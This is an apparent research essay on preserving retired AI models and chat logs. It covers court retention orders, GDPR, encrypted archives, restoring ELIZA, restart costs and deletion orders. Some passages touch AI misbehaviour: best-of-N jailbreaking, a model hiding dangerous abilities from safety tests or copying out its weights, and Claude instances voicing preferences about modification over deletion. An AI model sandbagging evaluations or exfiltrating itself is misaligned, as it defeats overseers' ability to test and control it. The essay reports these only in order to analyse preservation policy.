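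The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention contract. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. When ChatGPT users covered by the order deleted a chat, it disappeared from their view, but OpenAI kept the text.

OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with its promises to users and that complying would take substantial engineering work, since it had built its systems to delete this data. It told consumers that the order didn't change their control over whether their data was used for training (OpenAI). Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege", similar to the confidentiality of talking to a doctor or lawyer. VentureBeat reported anger among users who had believed their deleted chats were gone, and quoted Simon Willison's warning that paying API customers might move to other providers.

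District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it had to keep what it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

In a related dispute, the Times asked for a sample of 120 million older chats and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the chats that matched search terms, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

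Storage was a very small part of the burden. Even if the order had covered every AI conversation in the world, at the volume estimated for 2026, keeping one copy of the text from those 136 days would cost about $215,000 a year. OpenAI's objections concerned engineering and trust. Any developer that announced a permanent archive of deleted chats would face the same reaction from users, and couldn't cite a court order as the reason.

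### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days from its most capable group of models, which it calls Mythos-class. The rule applies even to customers whose contracts had previously ruled out storage. Anthropic's business customers objected to the requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under it. On Amazon's and Google's own platforms, the data stays with the cloud provider.

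Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each variation might look harmless by itself, and the developer can't notice the pattern if it discards every request immediately.

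Staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it under certain conditions, for example when an automated system flags it, and a log that those reviewers can't alter records each access. The exception to the 30-day limit seems to have widened slightly since June. The original version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed longer storage for data that was "part of a safety investigation", while the current version allows it for anything the automated systems have flagged.

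Within days of the release, Microsoft reportedly told employees that its lawyers were reviewing the terms, which in effect restricted internal use of Fable 5 (CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes why many other companies, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts with them. Some rules also limit who may see legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, so only the company's own staff can review flagged conversations.

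In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic and send warnings directly to the customer. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention until the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic later extended this to Fable 5.2.

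The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the warnings contain no prompts or responses, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. The customer pays for storage, which is cheap. If a bank's agents read and wrote a trillion tokens a month, the text would fill 4 terabytes and cost about $90 a month to store at Amazon's ordinary rates, before charges for reading and moving it.

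A stored copy is still mandatory except for customers on the temporary arrangement, so the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Before the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had correctly distinguished where a mandatory copy is stored from whether one is required.

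The change helps an archive because conversations that zero-retention contracts would have left unrecorded are now kept for 30 days, and a customer that holds its own logs could keep them for decades. But it also means Anthropic can no longer decide to save those conversations. Thousands of companies would each have to save their own, and few have any reason to. If one of them closes and loses its encryption keys, nobody can read its logs.

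### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to developers that offer their services to people in the EU, wherever the developers are based. Two of its rules restrict permanent archiving. *Storage limitation* (Article 5) lets a company keep data that identifies people only as long as its stated purpose requires. The *right to erasure* (Article 17) lets a user demand deletion if the company no longer needs the data, if the user withdraws the consent the company relied on, or if the user objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The company normally has a month to respond.

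Ana's log also contains information about other people. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, so her grandmother has no rights under it, but a living cousin whose illness is mentioned in a letter does. Keeping information about health, religion or political opinions requires a stronger justification, such as explicit consent or a specific law.

Both rules have exceptions for scientific or historical research and for archiving in the public interest. For these purposes, a company may keep data longer, and may refuse an erasure request if deletion would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Article 89 requires safeguards, including the use of anonymous data wherever that would be enough for the work.

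The research exception covers privately funded work, so a study of how models behave in long conversations could probably use it. The exception fits a revival archive less well. A researcher with a million conversations can usually do without Ana's, so it is hard to argue that granting her request would seriously impair the study. Someone who wants to save each instance could reply that deleting her log completely defeats the purpose for that instance. The reply is logical, but it treats the instance's survival as the research objective, and a regulator would probably regard that as preservation rather than research.

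The GDPR's preamble describes archiving as the work of bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of lasting public value, such as national archives. A developer can't give itself that duty, although archiving looks like a more natural fit. A parliament could create an archive of AI conversations and decide what it may hold.

A developer also cannot rely on the AI's interests to justify keeping conversations. The GDPR allows some processing for the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, but it defines a third party as a person, a legal entity or a public body, and a model is none of these. Under the present rules, a developer could probably keep conversations with the user's consent, but would have great difficulty keeping them after the user had asked for deletion.

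Ana herself can export her conversation and keep it for the rest of her life, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. However, an exported chat is usually too incomplete for an exact rebuild.

### A private record or part of an AI's life?

On some views, Ana's log is also what remains of the instance that worked with her. If she deletes the log, nobody can continue that instance, and current services let her delete it without asking the instance.

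The case for keeping a record for the instance's sake assumes that the instance has interests, that those interests include being continued, and that replaying its text would continue it. All three assumptions are uncertain, and Saad questions the last two in *Model weight preservation*. He imagines someone destroying nine of the ten machines that ran a conversation thread. Even if the tenth survives with the weights on it, he doesn't find it obvious that the thread survives. If a thread is a series of events on particular machines, storing its text would save even less. Text looks more valuable if survival depends on memory and character, because the log and the weights together can restore most of both.

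Ana's interest in privacy doesn't depend on any of this. Nobody can take back a leaked conversation, so the argument against irreversible acts supports protecting her privacy as well as keeping the archive. When she explicitly asks for deletion, it is hard to justify refusing her for such an uncertain benefit. But most people who delete a chat probably want nobody to read it, and may not care whether an unreadable copy exists. The proposed compromises try to use that difference.

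### Asking users to opt in

A developer could ask users whether it may archive their conversations. This is the easiest compromise to defend legally. It also does no harm to a rebuild, because the developer can store the complete log, including everything the user never saw. If 1% of the world's conversations were included, the text would fill about 480 terabytes and cost $5,760 a year to store.

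An opt-in archive would hold many friendly conversations but few from instances that did dull or unpleasant work, although those instances may have the strongest claim to compensation. People who are fond of a model would be the most likely to agree to storage, while a bank whose agents check invoices would almost certainly refuse. Some supporters would also let the model refuse storage, which would reduce the archive further.

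The timing of the request for consent could matter a lot. A service could ask when the user presses delete, and offer to remove the chat from the account while keeping a sealed copy. It would have to make refusing as easy as agreeing and let the user withdraw consent later. Ana's consent also wouldn't settle her cousin's rights.

### Sealing the archive

Encryption can keep a log intact while preventing anyone from reading it for decades. One possible design works as follows:

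1. The developer encrypts each conversation with its own random 32-byte key.
2. It encrypts each of those keys with a *public key*, which can lock data but not unlock it, and stores the results in a list.
3. It splits the matching *private key*, which alone can unlock them, into five shares, gives one to each of five independent trustees, and deletes its own copy. Any three shares together restore the key.

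The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for the last step in 1979. The developer treats the private key as a number and picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, to define a curve:

*y = key + ax + bx²*

Each trustee receives one point on the curve. Three points determine it completely and so reveal the key, which is the value of *y* where *x* is 0. Two points fit some curve for every possible key, so two dishonest trustees would learn nothing. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

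If Ana later withdraws, the developer deletes her entry from the list. Her encrypted text may remain on a dozen backup tapes, but nobody can decrypt it if every copy of the entry is gone. The entries for a billion conversations would take well under a terabyte.

A sealed log can be recovered exactly if enough trustees keep their shares. Suppose each of five trustees has a 30% chance of losing their share over 50 years, independently of the others. If opening the archive requires three shares, the chance of losing the whole archive is about 16%. Requiring only two shares would cut that to about 3%, but then any two trustees could open it.

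Privacy also depends on the encryption remaining secure. A thief could copy the archive now and wait until someone can break the encryption, and moving the original to a stronger method wouldn't protect the stolen copy. Courts are another risk. The New York Times order showed that litigation can override a promise to delete, and a judge might likewise order trustees to hand over their shares of the key. A law could reduce that risk. For example, the United States withholds personal census records for 72 years and Britain for 100, by which time most of the people in them have died.

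The GDPR still applies to sealed data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone, but it remains personal data for anyone who can. The operator of an archive designed to be opened one day would have difficulty claiming that nobody will ever be able to identify the people in it. Sealing would be a good safeguard for an archive that has a legal basis for keeping the data, such as consent or a special law.

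### Removing personal details

A developer could instead remove names, addresses and other identifying details. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous text. OpenAI already exempts chats from deletion if it has removed identifying details and the link to the user's account.

This compromise does the most damage to a rebuild. Suppose the first name in Ana's conversation is at token 200 and an archivist replaces it with a name that has the same number of tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the replacement changes the cache entries for the 99,800 tokens after it, in every layer but the first. The result belongs in Bostrom and Shulman's fourth category, a close replication at best. The replication might be very close if the conversation were a mathematics exercise. But Ana's instance spent three weeks on who married whom and which brother emigrated, and a version without those details would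 lose most of what distinguished it from other instances.

The removal may not even protect her. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. A set of family letters reveals much more than a list of searches.

An archivist could combine this method with sealing by keeping the edited text for research and encrypting a list of the removed details and their positions. If Ana's log had 2,000 such details at 20 bytes each, the list would take 40 kilobytes. Anyone with the key could restore the original text exactly, which would make a faithful rebuild possible again. For the same reason, the edited text would still count as personal data under the GDPR for anyone holding the key.

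## Would a stored model still run decades from now?

A model archived in 2026 could probably run in 2076 if the archive also held its software and test results, and if someone checked them from time to time. The extra files would cost about $1.50 a year to store. Running a revived 2-trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $53 to $214 an hour at current rental prices, or at least $460,000 for a full year.

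### What to store beside the weights

Suppose an archivist in 2076 has 4 terabytes of weights from Ana's model and nothing else. The weights are stored as named blocks of numbers. An expert could work out the number of layers from the blocks' names and sizes, but not every step of the model's calculation. The archivist would also lack the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Without it, nobody can turn a question into input or turn the model's output back into words.

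| Item | What goes wrong without it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the design | Nobody knows how to combine the weights | Under 1 MB |
| Tokenizer and the markers that separate turns | The model receives the wrong tokens | 10 MB |
| Code that runs the model, with its libraries | Someone has to write it again | 20 GB |
| Details of the number formats | The program misreads or wrongly rounds the weights | Under 1 MB |
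| System instructions and sampling settings | The model behaves differently from the one people used | Under 1 MB |
| Safety filters, often small models themselves | The model runs without its usual protections | 20 GB |
| Test inputs with recorded outputs | Nobody can confirm that the restart is correct | 100 MB |
| Decryption keys | Nobody can read the files | 32 bytes each |

Three copies of these 40 gigabytes cost about $1.50 a year at the reference price of $12 per terabyte. The keys should be stored apart from the files they open, because anyone who obtained both could read the files. Several people should hold the keys, since losing a 32-byte key could make all 4 terabytes unreadable.

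File formats differ in how much of what a model needs to run they contain. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares the formats of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used tools for building AI models. TensorFlow's SavedModel format includes the model's sequence of calculations, while PyTorch's safer loading option requires someone to build the model in code first. With some formats, loading the file can also run a malicious program hidden in it. An archivist would do better to store the weights as plain numbers and the code as readable text.

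Even a well-organised package depends on outside software. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes speech-recognition models whose weights, design and tokenizer are all in one file. Restoring them still requires a compatible version of NeMo, NVIDIA's software for such models.

The test outputs matter because a faulty restart can still produce fluent text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug from August 2025 in the step that picks the next token. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably the older Opus 3. Anthropic's usual tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

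An archivist should record the model's scores for the most likely tokens at each position, as well as its answers. These scores normally differ slightly in their last digits between replays, even when the model is running correctly, so the archive should hold results from several working machines to show how much variation is normal.

### How archives fail

The Digital Preservation Coalition writes in its 2025 report that digital materials "do not preserve themselves". The coalition's *About the Bit List*, which introduces a register of endangered digital material, lists obsolete technology, decaying media and failures of policy or business as causes of loss.

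Hard disks typically last three to five years in constant use, though many run longer. Manufacturers rate tape cartridges for up to 30 years in good conditions, but the drives that read them become obsolete sooner. Drives for LTO-9, a common type of tape, can read only LTO-9 and LTO-8 tapes, and LTO-10 drives can't read LTO-9 tapes.

The files need to be copied to new media about every five years for disks and every ten for tape. Replacing three tapes every ten years at roughly $100 per cartridge costs about $30 a year, not counting drives and labour. Archive services such as Amazon's include this copying in the storage price.

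A disk can also return a wrong bit without reporting an error. In the most common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.0130 changes it to 0.0129, which nobody would notice. But flipping the first bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 4 × 10³⁶, and one number that large can ruin every answer the model gives.

Checksums can detect both errors. An archivist can divide the 4-terabyte file into 62,500 pieces of 64 megabytes and store a 32-byte checksum for each, 2 megabytes in total. When a piece no longer matches its checksum, the archivist replaces it from another copy. This works even if all three copies are damaged, as long as each piece is intact in at least one of them. An annual check of all three copies adds the retrieval fees given earlier, about $30.

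Software can stop working even if every bit is intact. The code that runs a model depends on many libraries, a driver and a particular kind of chip, and their makers eventually stop supporting them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100 chip, which launched in 2017. NVIDIA dropped the chip from new versions of its programming software in 2025.

One remedy is *emulation*, in which a program imitates the old machine so that the old software runs unchanged. Another is to convert the model to a longer-lasting format. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (2025) describes a tool that converts physicists' trained models to ordinary Python or C++ code, or to ONNX, an open format that many programs can read. If an engineer who costs $400,000 a year needs a month to convert and test a large model, the work costs about $33,000, as much as 230 years of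 storage at $144 a year.

Security rules and copyright can also make it difficult to run a stored model. The Digital Preservation Coalition warns in its 2024 review that stricter security requirements make old software harder to use. infoDOCKET's *The Bit List of Digitally Endangered Species 2024 Interim Report* (2024) quotes the same review on community-made emulators that shut down after legal threats. Using a machine with no network connection would avoid most of the security problem, but the archive would still need permission to run all the software it holds.

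The people who know how to run a model also leave. The best protection is probably a restart drill, in which engineers who never worked on the model try to run it from the written instructions and record what is missing. Two engineers working for a week would cost about $15,000, plus roughly $2,000 for machines. A drill every five years would cost about $3,400 a year, more than 20 times as much as storing the weights.

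Few organisations do this work for AI models. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes recent work on AI preservation as modest. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a study of models for geographic data, found that 96.8% of them were on GitHub, where owners can delete a project or make it private. Only 1.6% were in a permanent archive. The best evidence about restoring AI systems after decades comes from much older programs.

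### The restoration of ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at MIT in the early 1960s. Its most famous script makes it imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum published a description, the script and a sample conversation in 1966, but not the program's code. Other programmers wrote imitations, and one in the language Lisp spread so widely that for about 50 years people believed the original was in Lisp too.

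Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, describe how they got the original running:

1. In 2021 Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers. Weizenbaum's estate allowed the team to publish it.
2. Text-recognition software struggled with the faded print, so two team members typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand.
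3. The team used an existing emulator of the IBM 7094, the computer ELIZA had run on, together with a restored copy of its operating system.
4. Several functions were missing. One called LETTER appeared in no manual they could find. From the code that used it, they worked out that it sorted characters into 14 categories, and they wrote a replacement.
5. ELIZA started, but crashed after the first sentence. The cause was a single missing character deep in the supporting code.

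ELIZA ran again on 21 December 2024, after about 60 years. The team tested it with the 1966 script and conversation, and its replies matched the 1966 ones except in two places. Both differences arose because the printout of the code came from a version without one of the published features. The team reports that 96% of the running code is exactly as they found it. They also found that ELIZA crashes when a user types a number, and left the fault in because it was part of the original.

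The team had unusual expertise. Of the two people who typed in the code, one had already written the closest known copy of ELIZA, and the other had written several versions of the software library ELIZA depends on. They also had a published conversation to test against. A developer archiving a model today can supply any missing functions, along with instructions and test conversations, while its staff still remember how everything works.

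Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, tried both emulation and rewriting on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from 1955–1956 that some regard as the first AI program. Moews wrote a Python program to run a version published in 1963, working mainly from the manual for the programming language that version used. The manual didn't say what one copying operation should do with an empty input, and the Logic Theorist depended on it. The researchers guessed, and old software running on an emulated IBM 7094 behaved the same way. After Moews worked around a bug in the 1963 code, the output was almost identical to the published results.

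The 1956 version was harder because people had only carried out its steps by hand. Moews had to invent some operations that the authors had never defined, and fix a routine that looped forever. A description that nobody has run on a machine may therefore be incomplete, even if its authors thought it was finished.

### Is a large model easier to restore?

Language models are large, but their calculations are simple, mostly multiplication and addition. Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek have described their models' designs in papers. Llama2.c, which Andrej Karpathy published in 2023, runs Llama 2 models with about 700 lines of code, roughly a quarter as many as ELIZA needs. Nearly everything that makes one model different from another is in the weights, which an archive can copy exactly.

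An archivist could run a stored model without GPUs if slow replies were acceptable. A 2-trillion-parameter model might use 40 billion parameters for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, an ordinary computer would have to read 80 gigabytes of weights per token. With a solid-state drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second, each token would take 16 seconds and a 300-token reply would take 80 minutes. That would be fast enough to confirm that the model still works, though too slow for a chat service.

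ELIZA survived on paper, but nobody could retype the 2 trillion weights of a large modern model. The software that serves large models is also much more complicated than Karpathy's program. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own optimisations. Anthropic also divides each model across tens of chips or more. Outsiders can't write a simple program to run a closed model, because they have never seen its design.

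A published model with a well-documented design will probably remain usable as long as someone keeps its files. For a closed model, the developer would need to write a slow, simple version of the code and test it against the real service before retiring the model. By the estimate above, that would take an engineer about a month.

### What a restart costs

Running a model at normal speed requires enough GPUs to hold all its weights in memory. An NVIDIA B200 has about 180 gigabytes. According to the Ukrainian news report *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), renting one in early December 2026 cost $8.92 an hour by one index and $6.62 by another. The training estimates use $2 an hour for the H100, an older and smaller chip. The table rounds up to complete eight-GPU servers.

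| Model | GPUs | One hour | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 8 | $53–$71 | $464,000–$625,000 |
| 2 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 24 | $159–$214 | $1.4–$1.9 million |
| 10 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 112 | $741–$999 | $6.5–$8.8 million |

Retrieving the files can take up to two days, so the archivist should do this before renting the GPUs. Loading the weights at 10 gigabytes a second then takes about seven minutes.

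Slower chips cost less to rent. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists a 96-gigabyte workstation GPU at a typical price of $1.38 an hour in mid-November. Twelve of them could hold the 4-bit model for about $17 an hour, but they would probably be in separate machines with slow connections between them.

For a model in constant use, buying a server is cheaper than renting one. At the earlier estimate of $110,000 a year for an eight-GPU server, renting is cheaper only if the model runs less than about four to six hours a day.

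These rents may not last. The two indexes rose 40% and 20% over the previous three months. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus in late November, while the index companies Сизов quotes saw at most one small dip. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Old models are especially vulnerable to this combination, because their hardware costs more while their users can switch to cheaper new models.

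### Would starting models on demand be cheap?

Anthropic says the cost of public access grows "roughly linearly" with the number of models it serves. This is plausible if every model must answer immediately, because each then needs its own loaded weights and maintenance. A reader of Mowshowitz's post questioned the claim, noting that OpenAI offers on the order of 100 models through its API. But a linearly growing cost can still be affordable, and many of those models may be small or closely related.

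Most of the hardware for rarely used models sits idle. *C2CServe* (2026) found that the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours observed. Models were also often busy at different times, so they can share machines. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for sharing GPUs between models at Alibaba. The system reduced the number of GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*.

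Tessera and Janus propose that Amazon start dedicated machines only when a customer needs them. They also suggest lowering the usage limits of customers who have not used a model for a long time, so that the developer can keep less capacity in reserve.

Other companies already do something similar with published models. FriendliAI may remove little-used models from its shared service but typically keeps them available on dedicated machines, according to *When is a model deprecated from Model API*. Nebius' *August 2026 deprecation notice* (2026) also leaves dedicated machines unaffected. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian system that loads rarely used models at the first request and unloads them when idle.

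These examples support Tessera and Janus on hardware costs. If customers used a retired 4-bit model for 100 hours a year, the GPUs would cost $5,300 to $7,100 a year. Maintaining the software would cost more, because a stored image works only while Amazon offers the chips it was built for. After that, someone has to adapt the model to new chips. If two engineers at $400,000 a year each spent three months on this every five years, the work would average $40,000 a year per model.

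On those assumptions, Tessera and Janus are right that most of the cost is in software, but starting machines on demand doesn't remove that cost. The total would still grow with each model, as Anthropic says, though much more slowly than if every model ran all the time. Keeping 20 retired versions would cost a little over $900,000 a year, less than a tenth of the cost of permanently renting a server for each.

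## What are the risks of keeping models, and how could retention be checked?

The main risk of keeping a retired model is theft, which matters most if the model turns out to be dangerous. Sealed offline storage makes theft much less likely but can't rule it out. Courts, regulators and bankruptcy can also destroy a model that its developer meant to keep. For less than $10 a year, a developer could prove every month that it still holds a file, but the proof is of little use unless an auditor has confirmed that the file is the real model.

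### A model too dangerous to keep

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts most of the reasons for keeping old models. He thinks the possibility that retirement harms a model deserves some precaution, and he finds the value to researchers fairly uncontroversial. But he rejects keeping weights so that models won't resist shutdown. He argues that people should never have built an AI if they have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking it.

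His main objection rests on the weakness of safety testing. Developers test for dangerous abilities before release, but a capable model might hide what it can do, and users have often discovered new abilities months later. Häggström imagines that Anthropic releases a model, finds that it is extremely good at making biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself, and has to shut it down quickly. If Anthropic keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or one of its "cousins" could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise if the danger is severe enough, and that it shouldn't have made the promise if such a case is plausible.

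The sentence stating Anthropic's promise has no exception for this case. Saad prefers a promise with safety exceptions. In *Model weight preservation*, he considers the objection that an ironclad promise might help people make deals with AI agents whose goals conflict with ours, and he answers that an absolute promise isn't credible. This seems right, since any AI capable of making a deal would expect a company to delete it in an emergency, whatever the company had said.

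Any exception would need limits, however. If Anthropic alone could decide when a model is too dangerous to keep, it could delete any model it found inconvenient. To guard against this, it could say in advance which dangers would justify deletion, ask an outside expert to confirm that a model poses one of them, and announce every deletion.

Deletion also achieves less than it seems to. The developer would have to find and delete every backup, late checkpoint and fine-tuned version with the same ability. If it kept the training data and code, it could train a similar model again, for about $12 million in the earlier trillion-parameter example. If it had already published the weights, deleting its own copy would make almost no difference.

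### Can secure storage answer the objection?

A reader commenting on Häggström's essay suggested moving the dangerous model to an offline, high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. Governments made a similar choice with smallpox, and two laboratories, one American and one Russian, still hold stocks of the virus decades after its eradication.

Remote attackers and other AI systems can't directly reach files stored without a network connection, and the stored model can't copy itself because it isn't running. Insiders, burglars and governments could still take the disks. Researchers who want to study the model also have to load it onto a working machine, which exposes it again.

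Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key. The developer can then split the key among several trustees with Shamir's method, as in the design for sealing conversation logs. Suppose again that each of five trustees has a 30% chance of losing their share over 50 years. Suppose each also has a 5% chance of letting a thief get it, and that all these events are independent.

| Shares needed to open the archive | Chance of losing the key by accident | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
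|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 16% | 1 in 860 |
| 4 | 47% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 in 3.2 million |

Requiring three shares seemed a reasonable compromise for Ana's letters. For a dangerous model, requiring four might be better, because losing the model by accident is less harmful than having it stolen. It also makes emergency deletion easy. If any two trustees destroy their shares, nobody can read any encrypted copy again, including tapes that have gone missing. This would serve the same purpose for the archive as the gasoline-filled sprinklers that Häggström, for vividness, suggests fitting in data centres.

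The remaining chance of theft could be too high. If a theft would kill a million people, a 1 in 33,000 chance amounts to 30 expected deaths, while the model that benefits from being kept may have no interests at all. The true chance could also be much higher, since one government might force several trustees to cooperate, and anyone who broke the encryption would not need the shares. Secure storage is a good solution for most models, but Häggström is right about the worst cases.

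The danger may also fade. Tessera and Janus argue that attackers want the newest models, because a model's ability is what limits serious attacks. They cite a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, and say older models could not have carried it out. They are defending public access to old models, but their argument applies even more strongly to models in a vault. A fixed deletion date could destroy a model just as it was becoming harmless. Reviewing every ten years whether to keep it would make more sense, although knowledge of biological weapons might stay dangerous for much longer.

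A developer could also delete the original and keep a version trained to lose the dangerous ability. Saad suggests, in a different context, that mild changes to the weights might preserve about as much of what matters as an exact copy, and reports that instances of two Claude models told him they would prefer modification. But training a model to lose an ability can hide the ability without removing it, so the developer would need to check whether a little more training brings it back.

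### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models because of the data used to develop them. It accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, of turning on face recognition for most users without asking and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. Under the settlement, the company had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. The order, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), covered anything developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Everalbum had 90 days to comply. In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed that it had.

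The FTC had already made such a demand in 2019, in the Cambridge Analytica case, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. Mintz lists later settlements with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC also required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms they had developed from them. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the remedy is a way to stop businesses from profiting further from such models.

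A company may delete models without being ordered to. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the dating site OkCupid gave its users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner in March 2026 without accusing Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai still deleted the photos and said it had deleted the models trained on them. Outsiders can't verify this, because a company can't prove that no copy of a file exists, although it can prove that it still has one.

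The words "in whole or in part" could be disastrous for an archive because, read literally, they would cover a model's later checkpoints, its fine-tuned versions and every backup, even if the disputed data made up a tiny part of the training text. However, these cases ended in settlements, so they don't show that a court would impose the same terms on a large language model.

Copyright cases could test that. The New York Times lawsuit that forced OpenAI to preserve deleted chats could also force it to destroy models. The newspaper's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 25 June, appears to keep the demand to destroy all GPT and other language models "that incorporate Times Works", and the training sets. For now the case probably protects these models, because OpenAI has to preserve relevant evidence.

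In early November, the court still had not decided whether the training was *fair use*, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the US government has sided with OpenAI on that question. A federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup in autumn 2026 but stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

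Even if the Times wins, destruction looks unlikely. João Marinotti, a law professor, wrote in Local News Matters early in the case that destruction must not prevent lawful activities and must be the only remedy that would stop the infringement. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT has many lawful uses, or that it could retrain its models without the articles. The copyright statute also lets a court choose some "other reasonable disposition" of infringing material. An archivist could ask the court to accept sealed storage on that basis, though it isn't clear that a judge would agree.

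Other plaintiffs have asked for less, or at least for something less specific. Publishers who sued Meta in May 2026 want infringing copies destroyed, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), discussing claims about a "pirated library", notes that Anthropic's reported $1.5 billion settlement with book authors included destroying disputed material. Deleting training files leaves stored weights intact but makes it impossible to repeat the training exactly.

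A demand to destroy "copies" reaches the weights only if a model is itself a copy of its training data. Courts in Germany and Britain gave different answers in November 2025:

- **Munich.** GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts made OpenAI's models reproduce song lyrics. The court held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the models, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports. The ruling was not final when the court issued it, as The Decoder notes.
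- **London.** The High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. It found that the model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures, according to another law firm, CMS. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree on the point.

If the Munich view prevails, an archive in Germany might infringe copyright just by storing GPT-4o. Keeping copies in several countries would help against conflicting national rules, but not against an order requiring the developer to delete every copy it controls. No court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model so far.

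### When the developer fails, is sold or changes its mind

Suppose Ana's developer goes bankrupt. Whoever manages the bankruptcy has to raise money for the creditors, and will probably find a buyer for the current model. A model retired eight years earlier earns nothing, but someone has to keep paying for its storage. If a bill goes unpaid, even one for a few hundred dollars, the cloud provider will eventually delete the model.

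If a buyer absorbed Anthropic and dissolved it, Anthropic's promise to keep the weights would end with the company. The buyer might still keep the files as trade secrets or out of caution.

A healthy company can also decide to stop keeping old models. A public statement about them is not obviously a contract with anyone, and the models can't sue. Anthropic's 30-day rule for conversations shows that a company may change its practice when its priorities change. Storage is so cheap that its cost is unlikely to make a company drop its promise about weights, but a lawsuit or a security scare might.

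Mowshowitz's remedy, having a successor take over the weights, works best if the developer arranges it while solvent. Under American law, a court can reverse a gift that an insolvent company made in the two years before its bankruptcy, so a last-minute donation of the weights might be undone. A prepaid fund would cover the storage bill, provided the fund is legally separate from the company. The earlier estimate was $4,800 for three copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model.

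### Who else could hold the weights?

The costs in this table are rough estimates for looking after the files, not for running the models.

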